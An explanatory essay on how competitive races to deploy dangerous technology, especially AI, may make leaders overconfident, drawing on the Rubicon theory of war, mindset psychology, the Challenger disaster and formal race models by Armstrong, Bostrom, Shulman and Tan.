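# Overconfidence in Races to Deploy Dangerous Technology

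## What overconfidence in a race means

Governments and companies sometimes compete to be first with a technology that could do enormous damage if it goes wrong. The United States hurried to build an atomic bomb in the 1940s because it feared a German one, and today a handful of companies are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). Most writing on such races deals with the incentives competitors have to take less care when they are in a hurry. But a race might also make leaders overconfident. When they come to think that a rival is close to success, they might become surer that they will win, or that their own version of the technology is safe, without having learned anything that justifies the added confidence.

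The main reason to suspect this comes from the study of war. In 2011 the political scientists Dominic Johnson and Dominic Tierney proposed in their Rubicon theory of war that leaders who see war as imminent shift from weighing options to carrying out a plan, and become overconfident as a result. Building a dangerous machine differs from fighting a war, so it is unclear whether the theory applies.

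People can also easily blame overconfidence for decisions that have other causes. Leaders may accept a risk that they have judged correctly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) found signs that players took more unsafe steps when they were behind in a laboratory race whose rules fixed the odds of a setback. Leaders may also overrate the rival. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recalls that several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed the project's lack of caution largely on wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress. The scientists could have made that mistake while judging their own work well. Some leaders also express confidence that they don't have.

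### What makes a contest a dangerous race

In these races, being first brings a large advantage, going faster means being less safe, and a failure may harm people who had no part in the decision.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple model to show how the first two fit together. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. A weaker team can therefore win by taking fewer precautions than a stronger one, which makes disaster more likely than if the stronger team had won.

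The third feature separates these races from the patent races economists have studied since the 1970s. In the older models, as Tan (2025) points out in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a competitor who fails loses at most the money it put in, whereas a catastrophe with a very powerful AI would harm everyone. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) builds this into its definition of an unsafe race, in which competition leads the teams to take risks that society would consider irresponsible. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) tries to measure how much of the hurry comes from the contest itself and how much from each developer bearing only part of the hazard.

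### Confidence as a probability

Confidence is easiest to treat as a probability. A leader who puts the chance of success at 80 per cent, or acts in a way that only makes sense at 80 per cent, is overconfident if the true chance is 60 per cent and underconfident if it is 90. Taking a big risk is not necessarily overconfident, because a leader who goes ahead with what she believes is a 10 per cent chance may have judged the odds correctly.

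It isn't obvious what the "true" chance of a one-time event is. A workable substitute is the probability that a careful, well-informed person would have given it on the evidence available at the time.

Psychologists have used the word for several different errors, which Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, sorted into three:

- Overestimation is thinking that your own ability, control or chance of success is greater than it is. A developer expects its safeguards to stop 99 attacks in 100, and they would stop 90.
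- Overplacement is thinking that you are better, relative to others, than you are. A laboratory director believes that her team is a year ahead of a rival that has already drawn level.
- Overprecision is being too certain that your estimate is accurate. A minister is 90 per cent sure that the enemy needs between 24 and 30 months, when the intelligence would fit anything from one year to five.

Evidence for one kind of overconfidence is not evidence for another. Collins notes in *Overconfidence* that most drivers think they are better than average. This is overplacement, and it doesn't show that a chief executive overestimated the gains from a disastrous merger.

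The first two often go in opposite directions. Suppose someone expects to score 5 out of 10 on a quiz and actually scores 2. The quiz felt hard, so she lowers her guess about her own score, perhaps to 3. She knows even less about how other people did, so her guess about them stays closer to 5. She has overestimated her own score and also concluded that she did worse than everyone else. Moore and Healy argue that this is the usual pattern on hard tasks, with the reverse on easy ones. In one study they cite, students gave themselves, on average, a 6 per cent chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz on the native plants of the Amazon, when the average should have been about 50 per cent. Similarly, buyers and sellers in a negotiation both tend to think that time pressure hurts them and helps the other side.

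This matters because building an untried technology under time pressure is about as hard as a task can be. If the quiz results carry over, leaders in a race are likely to overrate their own work while feeling, contrary to the popular picture of a swaggering competitor, that the rival is probably doing better. This is an extrapolation from students answering trivia questions, and a team that has led its field for years may not find the work hard in the same way.

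Overprecision is the most persistent of the three. When researchers ask people for ranges that should contain the right answer 90 per cent of the time, the ranges contain it less than half the time. Researchers cannot distinguish overprecision from overestimation when people give a single percentage on a yes-or-no question, such as whether a deployment will be safe, because someone who is too sure that the answer is yes makes both errors at once.

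### Winning and safety

A leader in a race can be confident about at least two things. Confidence in winning is the estimated probability of reaching the goal before the rival, and confidence in safety is the estimated probability that the leader's own deployment will not cause a disaster. In the notation of Armstrong and colleagues, the first concerns whether the leader's *c* − *s* is the highest, while the second concerns only the leader's *s*.

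A developer can underestimate its chance of winning a race while badly overestimating the safety of its technology. For example, a company director might think she has a 20 per cent chance of launching before her competitor, when the real figure is 35 per cent. She might also think that her system, if launched, has a 95 per cent chance of causing no disaster, when the real figure is 70 per cent. Someone who asked her only whether she expected to win would miss her overconfidence about safety and think she was cautious.

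News that a rival is close should normally lower a leader's confidence in winning, but it doesn't affect the safety of her own system unless she responds by cutting precautions. Suppose that the director does cut them, and the true chance of a safe launch falls from 90 per cent to 70, but she still believes it is 90. She has become overconfident by 20 points without raising any estimate, so a study that looked only for rising confidence would miss the change.

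Beliefs about relative safety have a pull of their own. Tan considers an actor who thinks that its own system is more likely to be safe than the rival's. In a winner-takes-all race, the gain from going first instead of second is then

π(self) × *V* − *I* + *D* × [π(self) − π(rival)]

where *V* is the value of the prize, *I* the cost of deploying, *D* the cost of a catastrophe, and each π the believed probability that a system is safe. Tan calls the last term the saviour premium. If the prize is worth 100 and a catastrophe would cost 1,000, then believing yourself just five percentage points safer than the rival adds 50 to the case for going first, which is half the value of the whole prize. The sum comes out the same whether the five points are real or a piece of overplacement. So the actors who fear a catastrophe most can have the strongest reason to hurry, if they also think well of their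 own precautions.

### Judging a single event

Given enough of a person's judgements, we can measure overconfidence by counting how many of the things they called 90 per cent likely turned out to be true. If only 70 per cent did, the person is overconfident. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) analysed more than 60,000 such assessments by about 2,000 national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident, although two minutes of training improved their performance significantly. Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025) adds that the bias appeared among civilians and soldiers, men and women, Americans and foreigners, and that the general public shares it. The survey questions were about the state of the world, such as the chance of a ceasefire in Ukraine by a certain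 date, so the answers can't show how a race affects people. But they suggest that the people who make security decisions are already overconfident before any race begins, so finding an overconfident leader during a race is not enough to show that the race was the cause.

A particular race happens only once, and there is no set of similar cases to count. One might still call a leader overconfident on five grounds, though each has a weakness.

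Some claims are too extreme for any fair reading of the evidence. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission that investigated the 1986 Challenger disaster, reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at around 1 in 100,000. At that rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. Yet 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier solid-fuel rocket flights had failed, about 1 in 25, and Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable even for mature rockets. Comparing claims with the evidence in this way catches only the most extreme ones. A minister who says 80 per cent when the true chance is 50 per cent will pass the test, and near-certainty is sometimes justified, for example when the supposed rival has no programme.

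A leader's estimate may also differ from those of other people who have studied the same question. Feynman collected four estimates of the chance that the shuttle's main engines would fail. Management put it at 1 in 100,000, the manufacturer's engineers at 1 in 10,000, engineers at NASA's Marshall centre at 1 in 300, and an independent consultant at 1 or 2 in 100. The spread shows that somebody was badly wrong, but it takes further evidence to show who. In a secret programme, the leader may know things that the other observers don't. The observers may also share a bias. If most of the officials whom Friedman surveyed err in the same direction, agreement among such officials is a poor benchmark.

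Ignored information is stronger evidence of overconfidence. On flights before the Challenger disaster, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the shuttle's boosters. Officials noted that the erosion was only a third as deep as the cut that made a seal fail in a test, and they called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the seals weren't designed to erode, so any erosion was a warning. But leaders get far more warnings than they can act on, and the important one stands out mainly after the disaster. Showing that they were overconfident therefore requires evidence that they had the information in time and that a fair reader would have lowered the estimated chance of success then.

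Most people judge confidence by the outcome, which is where hindsight misleads them most. A leader with a true 70 per cent chance of success will still fail three times in ten, and will then look like a fool. *What Do We Really Know* (2025) points out that historians usually know how the story ends, which the people living through it cannot. Collins remarks that stories of ruin through overconfidence rarely include any measurement of confidence before the fact. They also leave out the overconfident people who avoided ruin. Success misleads in the same way. NASA took each safe shuttle return as evidence that the seals were fine, which Feynman compared to surviving the first pull of the trigger in Russian roulette.

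Still, a single outcome can be strong evidence against an extreme estimate. Challenger was lost on the shuttle programme's 25th flight. If the risk on each flight was 1 in 100, the chance of at least one loss in 25 flights was about 22 per cent. If the risk was 1 in 100,000, as managers estimated, the chance was about 1 in 4,000. The accident is therefore strong evidence against the managers' estimate but hardly any evidence against an estimate of 1 in 100. Similarly, one failure is very weak evidence that a leader who gave a 70 per cent chance of success was overconfident.

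The last ground for calling rivals overconfident doesn't depend on the outcome. If two rivals each give themselves a 70 per cent chance and only one can win, their estimates add up to 140 per cent and at least one is too high. We can't tell from the sum which one it is, and the error may not come from bias. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments can read the balance of power differently and both expect good odds. Each may have reasoned sensibly from what it knew. The test also needs actual numbers, since two leaders who both speak of a "good chance" might each mean 45 per cent. It is of little use for judging confidence about safety, because two companies can both be 95 per cent sure that their systems are safe and both be right. One of them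 must be wrong only if each believes itself safer than the other.

All five grounds concern a leader's confidence at one moment. To tell whether a rival getting closer raised that confidence, one needs comparable estimates from before and after the leader began to see the rival as close, or a comparison with similar people who saw no rival coming.

### What leaders say and what they believe

Judging overconfidence also requires knowing what the leader believed, but the record usually contains only what the leader said. Leaders have good reasons to sound sure. *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* notes that in conflict, a confident leader attracts undecided allies, and that a large enough alliance may persuade the enemy to back down without a fight. In a technology race, the audience probably includes investors and recruits as well. Rendall and colleagues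 quote President Trump's declaration that "[w]e are leading China, and all others", which he could have made whether he was certain of it or worried. Leaders can also have reasons to sound less confident, since anyone asking for more money has a motive to say that the rival is about to win.

Private letters, minutes and internal forecasts are better evidence of real confidence, especially where the writer had nothing to gain by sounding confident. But even these can't always separate bluffing from belief, because a leader who starts out pretending to be confident may become so. *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* also notes that the best way to bluff others is to deceive yourself, because then no nervous gesture gives you away.

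An organisation's official estimate of a risk may be one that the people doing the work would reject. Estimates of the risk of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. Feynman concluded that management exaggerated the shuttle's reliability "to the point of fantasy", but he did not claim to know whether the managers believed it. If they did, very little of what their engineers knew was reaching them. The same article on strategic stability argues that bad news is less likely to reach autocratic rulers who prize loyalty over competence, and this seems likely to be true of bosses at some companies too.

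Officials can also stay confident because their standards have slipped. NASA at first certified an engine for a given running time only if two sample engines had each run for twice that time without failure. Then inspectors found cracks in the turbine blades of a fuel pump, the earliest after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. NASA set the limit for the blades at that same 1,375 seconds, and officials argued that only a completely broken blade should count as a failure. Feynman observed that no engine had yet failed by that definition. Management could keep quoting a risk more than three hundred times lower than the one its own engineers at Marshall gave.

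## The theory that a perceived point of no return raises confidence

Someone deciding whether to apply for a job needs to know the odds of getting it, but once she has decided, dwelling on them mostly keeps her from writing the application. The psychologists Heinz Heckhausen and Peter Gollwitzer argued in the 1980s that people think differently before and after such a decision. Johnson and Tierney used this idea to explain why leaders about to go to war often become more confident that they will win.

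### The model of action phases

In the Rubicon model of action phases, as Achtziger and Gollwitzer (2018) describe it in *Motivation and Volition in the Course of Action*, a person pursues a goal in four phases:

- In the predecisional phase, she weighs her wishes against one another by how desirable and how feasible each one is.
- In the preactional phase, she has settled on a goal and plans when, where and how to pursue it.
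- In the actional phase, she carries out the plan.
- In the postactional phase, she compares the result with what she wanted, and then stops, lowers her aims or tries again.

The model is named after the Rubicon, the river that Julius Caesar crossed with his army in 49 BC, committing himself to civil war. In the model, a person crosses the Rubicon when she stops weighing her options and commits to a goal.

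People who are still choosing a goal need accurate information, including bad news. In this deliberative mindset, they are open to information of all kinds and judge their chances fairly realistically. Once they have chosen, they enter an implemental mindset, in which they concentrate on carrying out the plan, ignore whatever doesn't help them do so, and think better of the goal and their chances of reaching it. This optimism helps them persist, since people who keep doubting a goal are likely to drop it at the first difficulty.

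Heckhausen and Gollwitzer compared only two states of mind in their 1987 paper, one before a decision and one after it, although they usually get the credit for the whole model. *Deliberative and Implemental Mind-Sets* (1990) credits the model's four phases to an earlier work by Heckhausen. The other two phases have their own mindsets, one for acting and one for evaluating the result. Achtziger and Gollwitzer noted in 2018 that researchers had yet to test either.

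People don't need to choose a goal freely to enter the implemental mindset. Heckhausen and Gollwitzer (1987), in *Thought Contents and Cognitive Functioning in Motivational versus Volitional States of Mind*, showed this with 82 university students who expected to take a creativity test. Each student was to write a story around a set of pictures, either in colour or in black and white. Half the students chose their set, and the experimenter assigned one to the others. She interrupted some students before the set was chosen or assigned and others afterwards, and asked what they had been thinking about.

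Students who were about to choose had mostly been weighing the options. They averaged 3.34 such thoughts, compared with 0.79 for students who had just chosen a set and 0.84 for students who had just been assigned one. Both of these latter groups had begun to think about how to write the story. Heckhausen and Gollwitzer concluded that people's state of mind depends on whether they feel called upon to carry out a goal, whoever picked it. A leader who thinks a rival has left her no choice might therefore be in the same state of mind as one who wanted the contest.

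These studies don't show an effect on confidence, because the researchers recorded what the students thought about and, in a second study, how many words they could remember, but not how sure they were of doing well. Students who were still waiting to receive their pictures also knew that a test was coming, yet they did little weighing and their minds often wandered. Knowing that a contest is coming may not change people's thinking until they have something definite to carry out.

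### From expecting war to overconfidence

*Crossing the Rubicon* (International Security, 2011), a policy brief summarising Johnson and Tierney's theory, reports that in many wars, from 1914 to the invasion of Iraq in 2003, people became more confident of victory as the fighting drew near. This is puzzling because the approach of war doesn't by itself improve anyone's chance of winning, and one might expect people to worry more.

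Their explanation starts with leaders coming to believe that war is imminent. Leaders may believe this because they have decided to fight. They may also feel trapped, because they think the enemy is about to attack or has left them no acceptable alternative. Or events may be so chaotic that war seems to be coming whatever anyone does. In each case, according to Johnson and Tierney, leaders stop asking whether to fight and start asking how, which puts them in an implemental mindset.

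Johnson and Tierney go further than the psychology. Heckhausen and Gollwitzer put the Rubicon at the moment a person takes on a goal, whereas Johnson and Tierney put it at the moment a leader comes to believe that war is near. This step is plausible because a leader who expects an attack next month usually has a defence to plan, but she might also spend the month looking for a way to avoid war.

Once leaders are in an implemental mindset, six biases grow stronger:

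- Closed-mindedness: they pay less attention to new information, especially if it calls the plan into question.
- Biased information processing: they read the information they do take in as support for what they have already chosen.
- Cognitive dissonance: people dislike holding beliefs that clash with what they have done, so after a choice they think better of the option they took and worse of the one they turned down.
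- Self-serving evaluations: they think that they are more skilful than they are.
- Illusion of control: they believe that they influence events more than they do, even events that depend largely on chance.
- Optimism: they expect things to turn out well and rate their chance of success too highly.

The result is overconfidence, mostly overestimation. Closed-mindedness can also cause overprecision, because a leader who ignores new evidence will feel surer of her estimate than she should. If she compares her skills with the enemy's, self-serving evaluations can cause overplacement. Optimism about success is hard to tell apart from the overconfidence it supposedly helps to cause, so the theory is easier to test by its prediction about timing. Confidence should rise when leaders come to see war as imminent, even if they have learned nothing new about the balance of forces.

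Overconfident leaders then make riskier plans. The brief gives the example of 1914, when Austria-Hungary, France, Germany and Russia all adopted ambitious offensive strategies and failed to prepare for a long war.

They also have less reason to compromise. Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth 100, and a war would cost each 10. If each gives itself a 50 per cent chance of winning, fighting is worth 50 − 10 = 40 to each, so both would do better with any split that gives each more than 40. If each gives itself a 60 per cent chance, fighting seems to be worth 50 to each, and only an even split can satisfy both. At 65 per cent, each wants at least 55, so no split can satisfy both.

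### How a false belief can bring about a war

The theory matters more when a war is avoidable, because a false belief that it is imminent can then help cause it. If a war is certain to happen, overconfidence can only affect how leaders fight it.

Suppose a leader mistakes a neighbour's military exercise for preparations to invade. She starts planning for war and becomes surer that she would win. She rejects a settlement she would have accepted a month earlier and moves troops to the border. The neighbour sees the troops, concludes that war is coming, and goes through the same change. Soon both are right that war is imminent, although neither wanted it when the exercise began.

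A government that takes a crisis to the brink usually hopes that the other side will see how close war is and back down. If Johnson and Tierney are right, the other side may instead grow more confident and less willing to give way once it is convinced that war is close. They argue that brinkmanship is therefore more dangerous than scholars had thought.

### Applying the theory to a technology race

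Johnson and Tierney expect implemental mindsets to be powerful in other areas too, "from election campaigns to the economy". AI safety researchers have worried separately that the illusion of control could lead developers to misjudge their systems. But nobody appears to have published work applying the Rubicon theory to a technology race, so what follows is an inference from a theory about war.

Leaders can come to see a technology race as imminent in much the same ways as they do a war. A company may choose to compete. It may feel trapped because its directors think a rival will build the technology whether or not they do. Or investment, recruitment and product launches may pick up so quickly that a race seems to have started without anyone deciding on one. A mistaken belief can also be self-fulfilling, perhaps more easily than in war. If one laboratory speeds up because it wrongly believes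 its rival is close, the rival has a reason to speed up too.

The shift to an implemental mindset is less certain. A country that is about to be invaded has to fight or surrender, but a company whose rival is six months from a breakthrough doesn't have to launch anything. Believing that the race is on may commit its director to competing while she is still deciding whether any particular system is safe enough to deploy. She should then be in an implemental mindset about competing but a deliberative one about deployment, so the theory would give a reason to expect overconfidence about winning but not about safety.

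However, mindsets can spread from one task to another. Psychologists often induce an implemental mindset by asking people to plan a personal project, then observe its effects on an unrelated task. Gollwitzer and Keller (2016), in *Mindset Theory*, call this spread the most striking quality of mindsets. A director who spends the morning planning how to beat a rival might therefore judge a safety report too favourably in the afternoon.

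The bias may also affect estimates of safety more than estimates of winning. Gollwitzer and Keller describe studies in which people in an implemental mindset felt less exposed to misfortune than their peers, and the effect was larger for misfortunes that seemed controllable, such as developing a drinking problem. Achtziger and Gollwitzer report that the mindset made no difference for events people saw as uncontrollable, such as a terrorist attack. A director probably feels that she has much more control over her own system's safety than over her rival's progress.

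It is also unclear whether a participant in a technology race would look down on a rival. Achtziger and Gollwitzer describe an experiment in which people in an implemental mindset belittled a potential competitor more than people in a deliberative mindset did, but only if they thought they wouldn't have to compete. When they expected to compete and get feedback on how they did against the other person, the difference vanished. Participants in a technology race do have to compete, so overplacement may be the part of the theory that applies least well to them.

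A more serious difficulty is that the effects of an implemental mindset weaken over time after researchers induce it. A political crisis may last for weeks, but a technology race can last for years. The effects lasted longer in an experiment where people kept receiving feedback on their performance, and AI developers receive plenty of feedback from tests and sales. Bad feedback can also correct the illusion of control, but most of the feedback developers receive concerns how well a system works. A developer whose precautions are too weak may receive no bad news about them until a disaster happens, just as NASA took each safe return of the shuttle as reassurance about its seals.

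A long race also contains many decisions, such as whether to start a project, then whether to train a larger system, then whether to let customers use it. Each decision could start a new round of weighing, planning, acting and evaluating. If so, leaders will spend much of the race in the actional and postactional phases, where there is almost no evidence about confidence. According to the model, people who are evaluating a result should be accurate, while people who are acting should ignore doubts about the goal but accurately read the signs that guide their work. Leaders may instead treat the whole race as one goal and each deployment as a step towards it, in which case they would never go back to asking whether to deploy at all.

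The consequences of overconfidence should carry over better. An overconfident developer might shorten its tests or set an unrealistic launch date. *The Role of Deliberative Versus Implemental Mindsets in Time Prediction* reports that people in an implemental mindset expected to complete their personal goals sooner than people in a deliberative one. Their predictions may have been right, since Gollwitzer and Keller add that people in an implemental mindset also finished their tasks faster.

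Overconfidence about safety can make an agreement to slow down a technology race harder to reach, even if no one becomes surer of winning. Suppose two companies can either divide a market worth 100 or race for all of it, at an expected cost of 10 each from accidents. If each has an even chance of winning, racing is worth 40 to each, so both would accept any split that gives each a share from 40 to 60. Now suppose both still judge their chances of winning correctly but underestimate the expected cost of accidents at 5. Racing then seems worth 45 to each, so the acceptable range shrinks by half, to shares from 45 to 55.

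A rival who is close to winning can also hurry a leader without biasing her judgment. In the model, people's readiness to act on a plan depends partly on how the present opportunity compares with later ones. If a rival is about to win, waiting offers very little, so a leader may launch early even though her estimates haven't changed.

### Groupthink, filtering and motivated reasoning

The Rubicon theory concerns what happens in a leader's mind, but organisations can also produce overconfidence. In the 1970s, the psychologist Irving Janis used the word groupthink for the tendency of close-knit groups to value agreement over a realistic view of their options. Members keep their doubts to themselves, and each takes the others' silence for agreement. A team that has worked together for years against a common rival seems prone to this.

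Bad news can also be lost as it passes up through an organisation. Suppose a warning has to pass through three layers of management, and each layer passes on 70 per cent of the warnings it receives and all of the good news. Only about a third of the warnings reach the top. The director may judge what she sees fairly and still be badly overconfident, even if no manager hid very much.

Motivated reasoning is a third possibility. People whose careers, money or reputations depend on a project have reason to want it to be safe, and they may look harder for flaws in unwelcome evidence than in welcome evidence. An engineer who has spent five years on a system may sincerely find the case against it weak.

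In principle, evidence could distinguish these explanations. If filtering is the cause, junior staff should be more worried than their bosses, as NASA's engineers were about the shuttle. If groupthink is the cause, people should admit more doubt in private than in meetings. Motivated reasoning should be worst among those with the most to gain, and it may start long before any rival appears. Unlike the other three, the Rubicon theory should apply even to someone who works alone, hears all the news and gains nothing from the project, once she has moved from weighing it to carrying it out.

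An implemental mindset and the organisational mechanisms probably occur together, and a leader in that mindset may make the organisational mechanisms worse. Johnson and Tierney recount that after the decision to invade Iraq, officials sidelined or excluded sceptics, and American planners were extremely overconfident about stabilising the country. A close rival could also strengthen each of the organisational mechanisms. Managers have less time for objections, secrecy reduces the number of people who can raise them, and the rewards for winning seem nearer. So a rise in confidence as a rival approaches would fit the Rubicon theory but wouldn't show that a change of mindset caused it.

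### What an implemental mindset is good for

An implemental mindset can help people succeed. Achtziger and Gollwitzer describe experiments in which it made people persist longer at a difficult puzzle and perform better at a task, and their optimism accounted for part of the improvement. But when a task came to seem impossible, people in an implemental mindset gave up sooner than those in a deliberative one.

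Some of the added confidence may therefore be justified. If a team raises its estimate of success from 50 to 65 per cent, and the extra effort raises its true chance from 50 to 55, it is overconfident by 10 points instead of 15. Johnson and Tierney accept that the mindset could improve a country's chance of victory in the same way. But if both sides in a race work harder, each may end up with the same chance of winning as before. The extra work also does nothing for safety unless some of it goes into precautions.

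People in an implemental mindset can also be good at learning which risks to take. Achtziger and Gollwitzer describe a ring-tossing game in which players could earn more by standing further from the peg. Players in an implemental mindset began at moderate distances, took more risk as they learned how good they were, and earned more than players in a deliberative mindset, who stayed at moderate distances throughout. This approach is sensible when a miss costs a little money, but a developer can't learn its limits this way if one failure could be a catastrophe.

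### Safeguards

Johnson and Tierney doubt that leaders can resist these biases by willpower, because people find them hard even to recognise. They recommend changing how leaders make decisions, by keeping a policy's sceptics involved after it is adopted and perhaps appointing a devil's advocate to challenge optimistic forecasts.

The timing of the challenge matters. Gollwitzer and Keller describe a study in which people who had already set a goal became more committed to it after being asked to weigh its advantages and disadvantages again, apparently because they used the exercise to justify their choice. People who had not yet decided became less inclined to pursue the goal. A devil's advocate who speaks up after the director has committed herself might therefore strengthen her resolve. Holding the review before she commits would be safer, as would giving the decision to someone who has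 no earlier choice to defend.

Leaders should also consider that a rival may have become overconfident and reckless, even if their own judgement is still sound. In a technology race, a company therefore can't assume that announcing a breakthrough will discourage its competitors. The news might persuade them that the decisive moment has come and lead them to take more risks.

Johnson and Tierney advise leaders to make plans long before a crisis, while they can still judge the risks impartially. They suggest that the Iraq War might have gone better if the United States had used General Anthony Zinni's 1999 plan, which called for 400,000 troops. A developer could similarly decide, before a rival comes close, which test results would stop a launch.

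Early planning also has a risk, however. Achtziger and Gollwitzer cite an experiment in which people made a decision sooner if they had already planned how they would act on it. A company that draws up a detailed launch plan as a precaution could stop asking whether to launch. Planning the conditions for stopping in equal detail might reduce that risk, though the experiment didn't test this.

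## Risk-taking and selection without a change of mindset

A leader with a close rival can deploy a dangerous system early while judging all the odds correctly. To an outsider, this would look much like the hurry that an implemental mindset is supposed to cause.

### When deploying early is the better bet

Suppose a developer values a safe win at 100, a disaster at 0 and the rival deploying first at 14. The 14 reflects both the chance that the rival causes a disaster and how little the developer values the rival's success. If the developer waits, further testing will cut the risk of disaster from its own system to 2 per cent, but the rival may deploy first.

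If the rival has a 10 per cent chance of arriving first, waiting is worth

0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 14 = 89.6

Deploying now is worth 100 minus the percentage risk of disaster, so it is better than waiting only if that risk is below 10.4 per cent. If the rival has a 50 per cent chance, waiting is worth 56, and deploying is better at any risk below 44 per cent. The highest acceptable risk has more than quadrupled, although neither the developer's system nor its opinion of the system has changed.

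Now suppose the rival has a 50 per cent chance and the true risk of deploying is also 50 per cent. Deploying is worth 50 and waiting 56, so the developer should wait. A leader who believes the risk is 30 per cent will value deploying at 70 and go ahead. If the rival's chance had been 10 per cent, the same leader would have waited despite her mistake, because deploying would then be the better choice only at a risk below 10.4 per cent. The deployment therefore depended on both the close rival and the leader's overconfidence.

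Overestimating the rival can do more damage. Suppose the rival's true chance is 10 per cent but the leader thinks it is 60 per cent. She will then accept any risk of disaster up to 52.4 per cent, so she will deploy a system that she correctly believes has a 50 per cent chance of causing one. In doing so, she gives up an option worth 89.6 for one worth 50.

A leader's choice can also be right by her own values but reckless by everyone else's. Suppose the rival would cause a disaster 30 per cent of the time, and the leader values a safe win by the rival at only 20, so that the rival's arriving first is worth 14 to her. It would be worth 70 to bystanders who don't care who wins. If the rival has a 50 per cent chance of arriving first, bystanders would want the leader to deploy only if the risk were below 16 per cent, while she would accept up to 44 per cent.

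Some people would accept a high risk even without a rival. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building an AI far more capable than humans to having risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. He argues that if only the interests of people alive today count, even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. In the example, suppose that waiting reduces the value of a safe win by a fifth, because people whom the technology could have cured die first. With no rival, deploying would then be better than waiting at any risk below 21.6 per cent. Others may reject these values, but a leader who holds them and deploys at a risk of 20 per cent may have estimated the risk accurately.

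### How a close rival reduces precautions

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI, so every precaution costs a team some of its chance of winning. How many precautions the teams take depends on these quantities:

- Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing. A team values its own safe AI at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's safe AI at 1 − *e*. At an enmity of 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.
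- The number of teams is *n*.
- The range of capability is µ. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. When µ is large, skill mostly decides the race, and when it is small, a weak team can win by cutting precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the teams reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing its own choice alone.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leading team is ahead of the second by Δ. If the leading team chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Overtaking is worth about *s* − Δ to the second team, and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The leading team can keep its lead only if overtaking isn't worthwhile, which limits its safety to Δ/*e*.

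At an enmity of 1, a team with a lead of 0.6 can therefore choose a safety of 0.6, which leaves a 40 per cent chance of disaster. If its lead shrinks to 0.3, the chance of disaster rises to 70 per cent. The leader takes more risk as its rival catches up, as one might expect from overconfidence, even though nobody in the model has made a mistake.

Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when teams know less. With µ at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

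| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest because a team has no special reason to gamble or hurry if it doesn't know that it is weak or that a rival is close. When each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can make the race safer, because only weak teams gamble and the winner of a large field is unlikely to be weak. With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, increasing the number of teams from two to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3 per cent to about 1.3 per cent.

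The ignorant teams in this model are still unbiased. They know the range that capabilities come from and exactly how dangerous their own AI would be. Having false information is different from having none. Trager (2024) notes in *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* that a competitor who overestimates a rival may put too much into capability and so create more risk than if it had known the truth. A competitor who learns that it is far behind may instead give up, which lowers the risk. So telling rivals the truth about each other could make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on what they believed before.

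### Racing at an expected loss

Tan's saviour premium, the extra reason to hurry that comes from thinking yourself safer than the rival, is an addition to a simpler model in which the two are equally safe. In that model, the size of the catastrophe has no effect on whether a competitor wants to go first. If π is the chance that a system is safe, *V* the prize, *D* the cost of a catastrophe and *I* the cost of deploying, then in a winner-takes-all race

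going first is worth π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

going second is worth −(1 − π)*D*

The catastrophe appears in both lines, because it would harm the second competitor just as much. The gain from going first is therefore π*V* − *I*, however large *D* is.

Suppose the chance of safety is 90 per cent, the prize is 50, the loss from a catastrophe is 1,000 and the cost of deploying is 9. Going first is worth 45 − 100 − 9 = −64, and going second is worth −100. A competitor who knows these numbers will still deploy, because an expected loss of 64 is better than one of 100. With the other numbers unchanged, deploying brings an expected loss, but a smaller one than going second, for any prize between 10 and about 121. Tan calls this range the suicide region and contrasts it with a nuclear standoff, where a country that holds back normally survives, so a more destructive war makes striking first less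 attractive.

The result depends heavily on the belief that the rival will deploy if you don't. If the rival would also hold back, restraint would be worth 0 and going first would lose 64. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that states considering a race to superintelligence face a trust dilemma of this kind. Each would prefer that everyone hold back, and each will race only if it believes that others will. A government could therefore estimate the technology's danger perfectly and still cause a disaster by misjudging its rival's intentions.

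Firms may also race to build a technology whose expected harm exceeds its expected benefit if they have enough competitors. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work. As more firms enter, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

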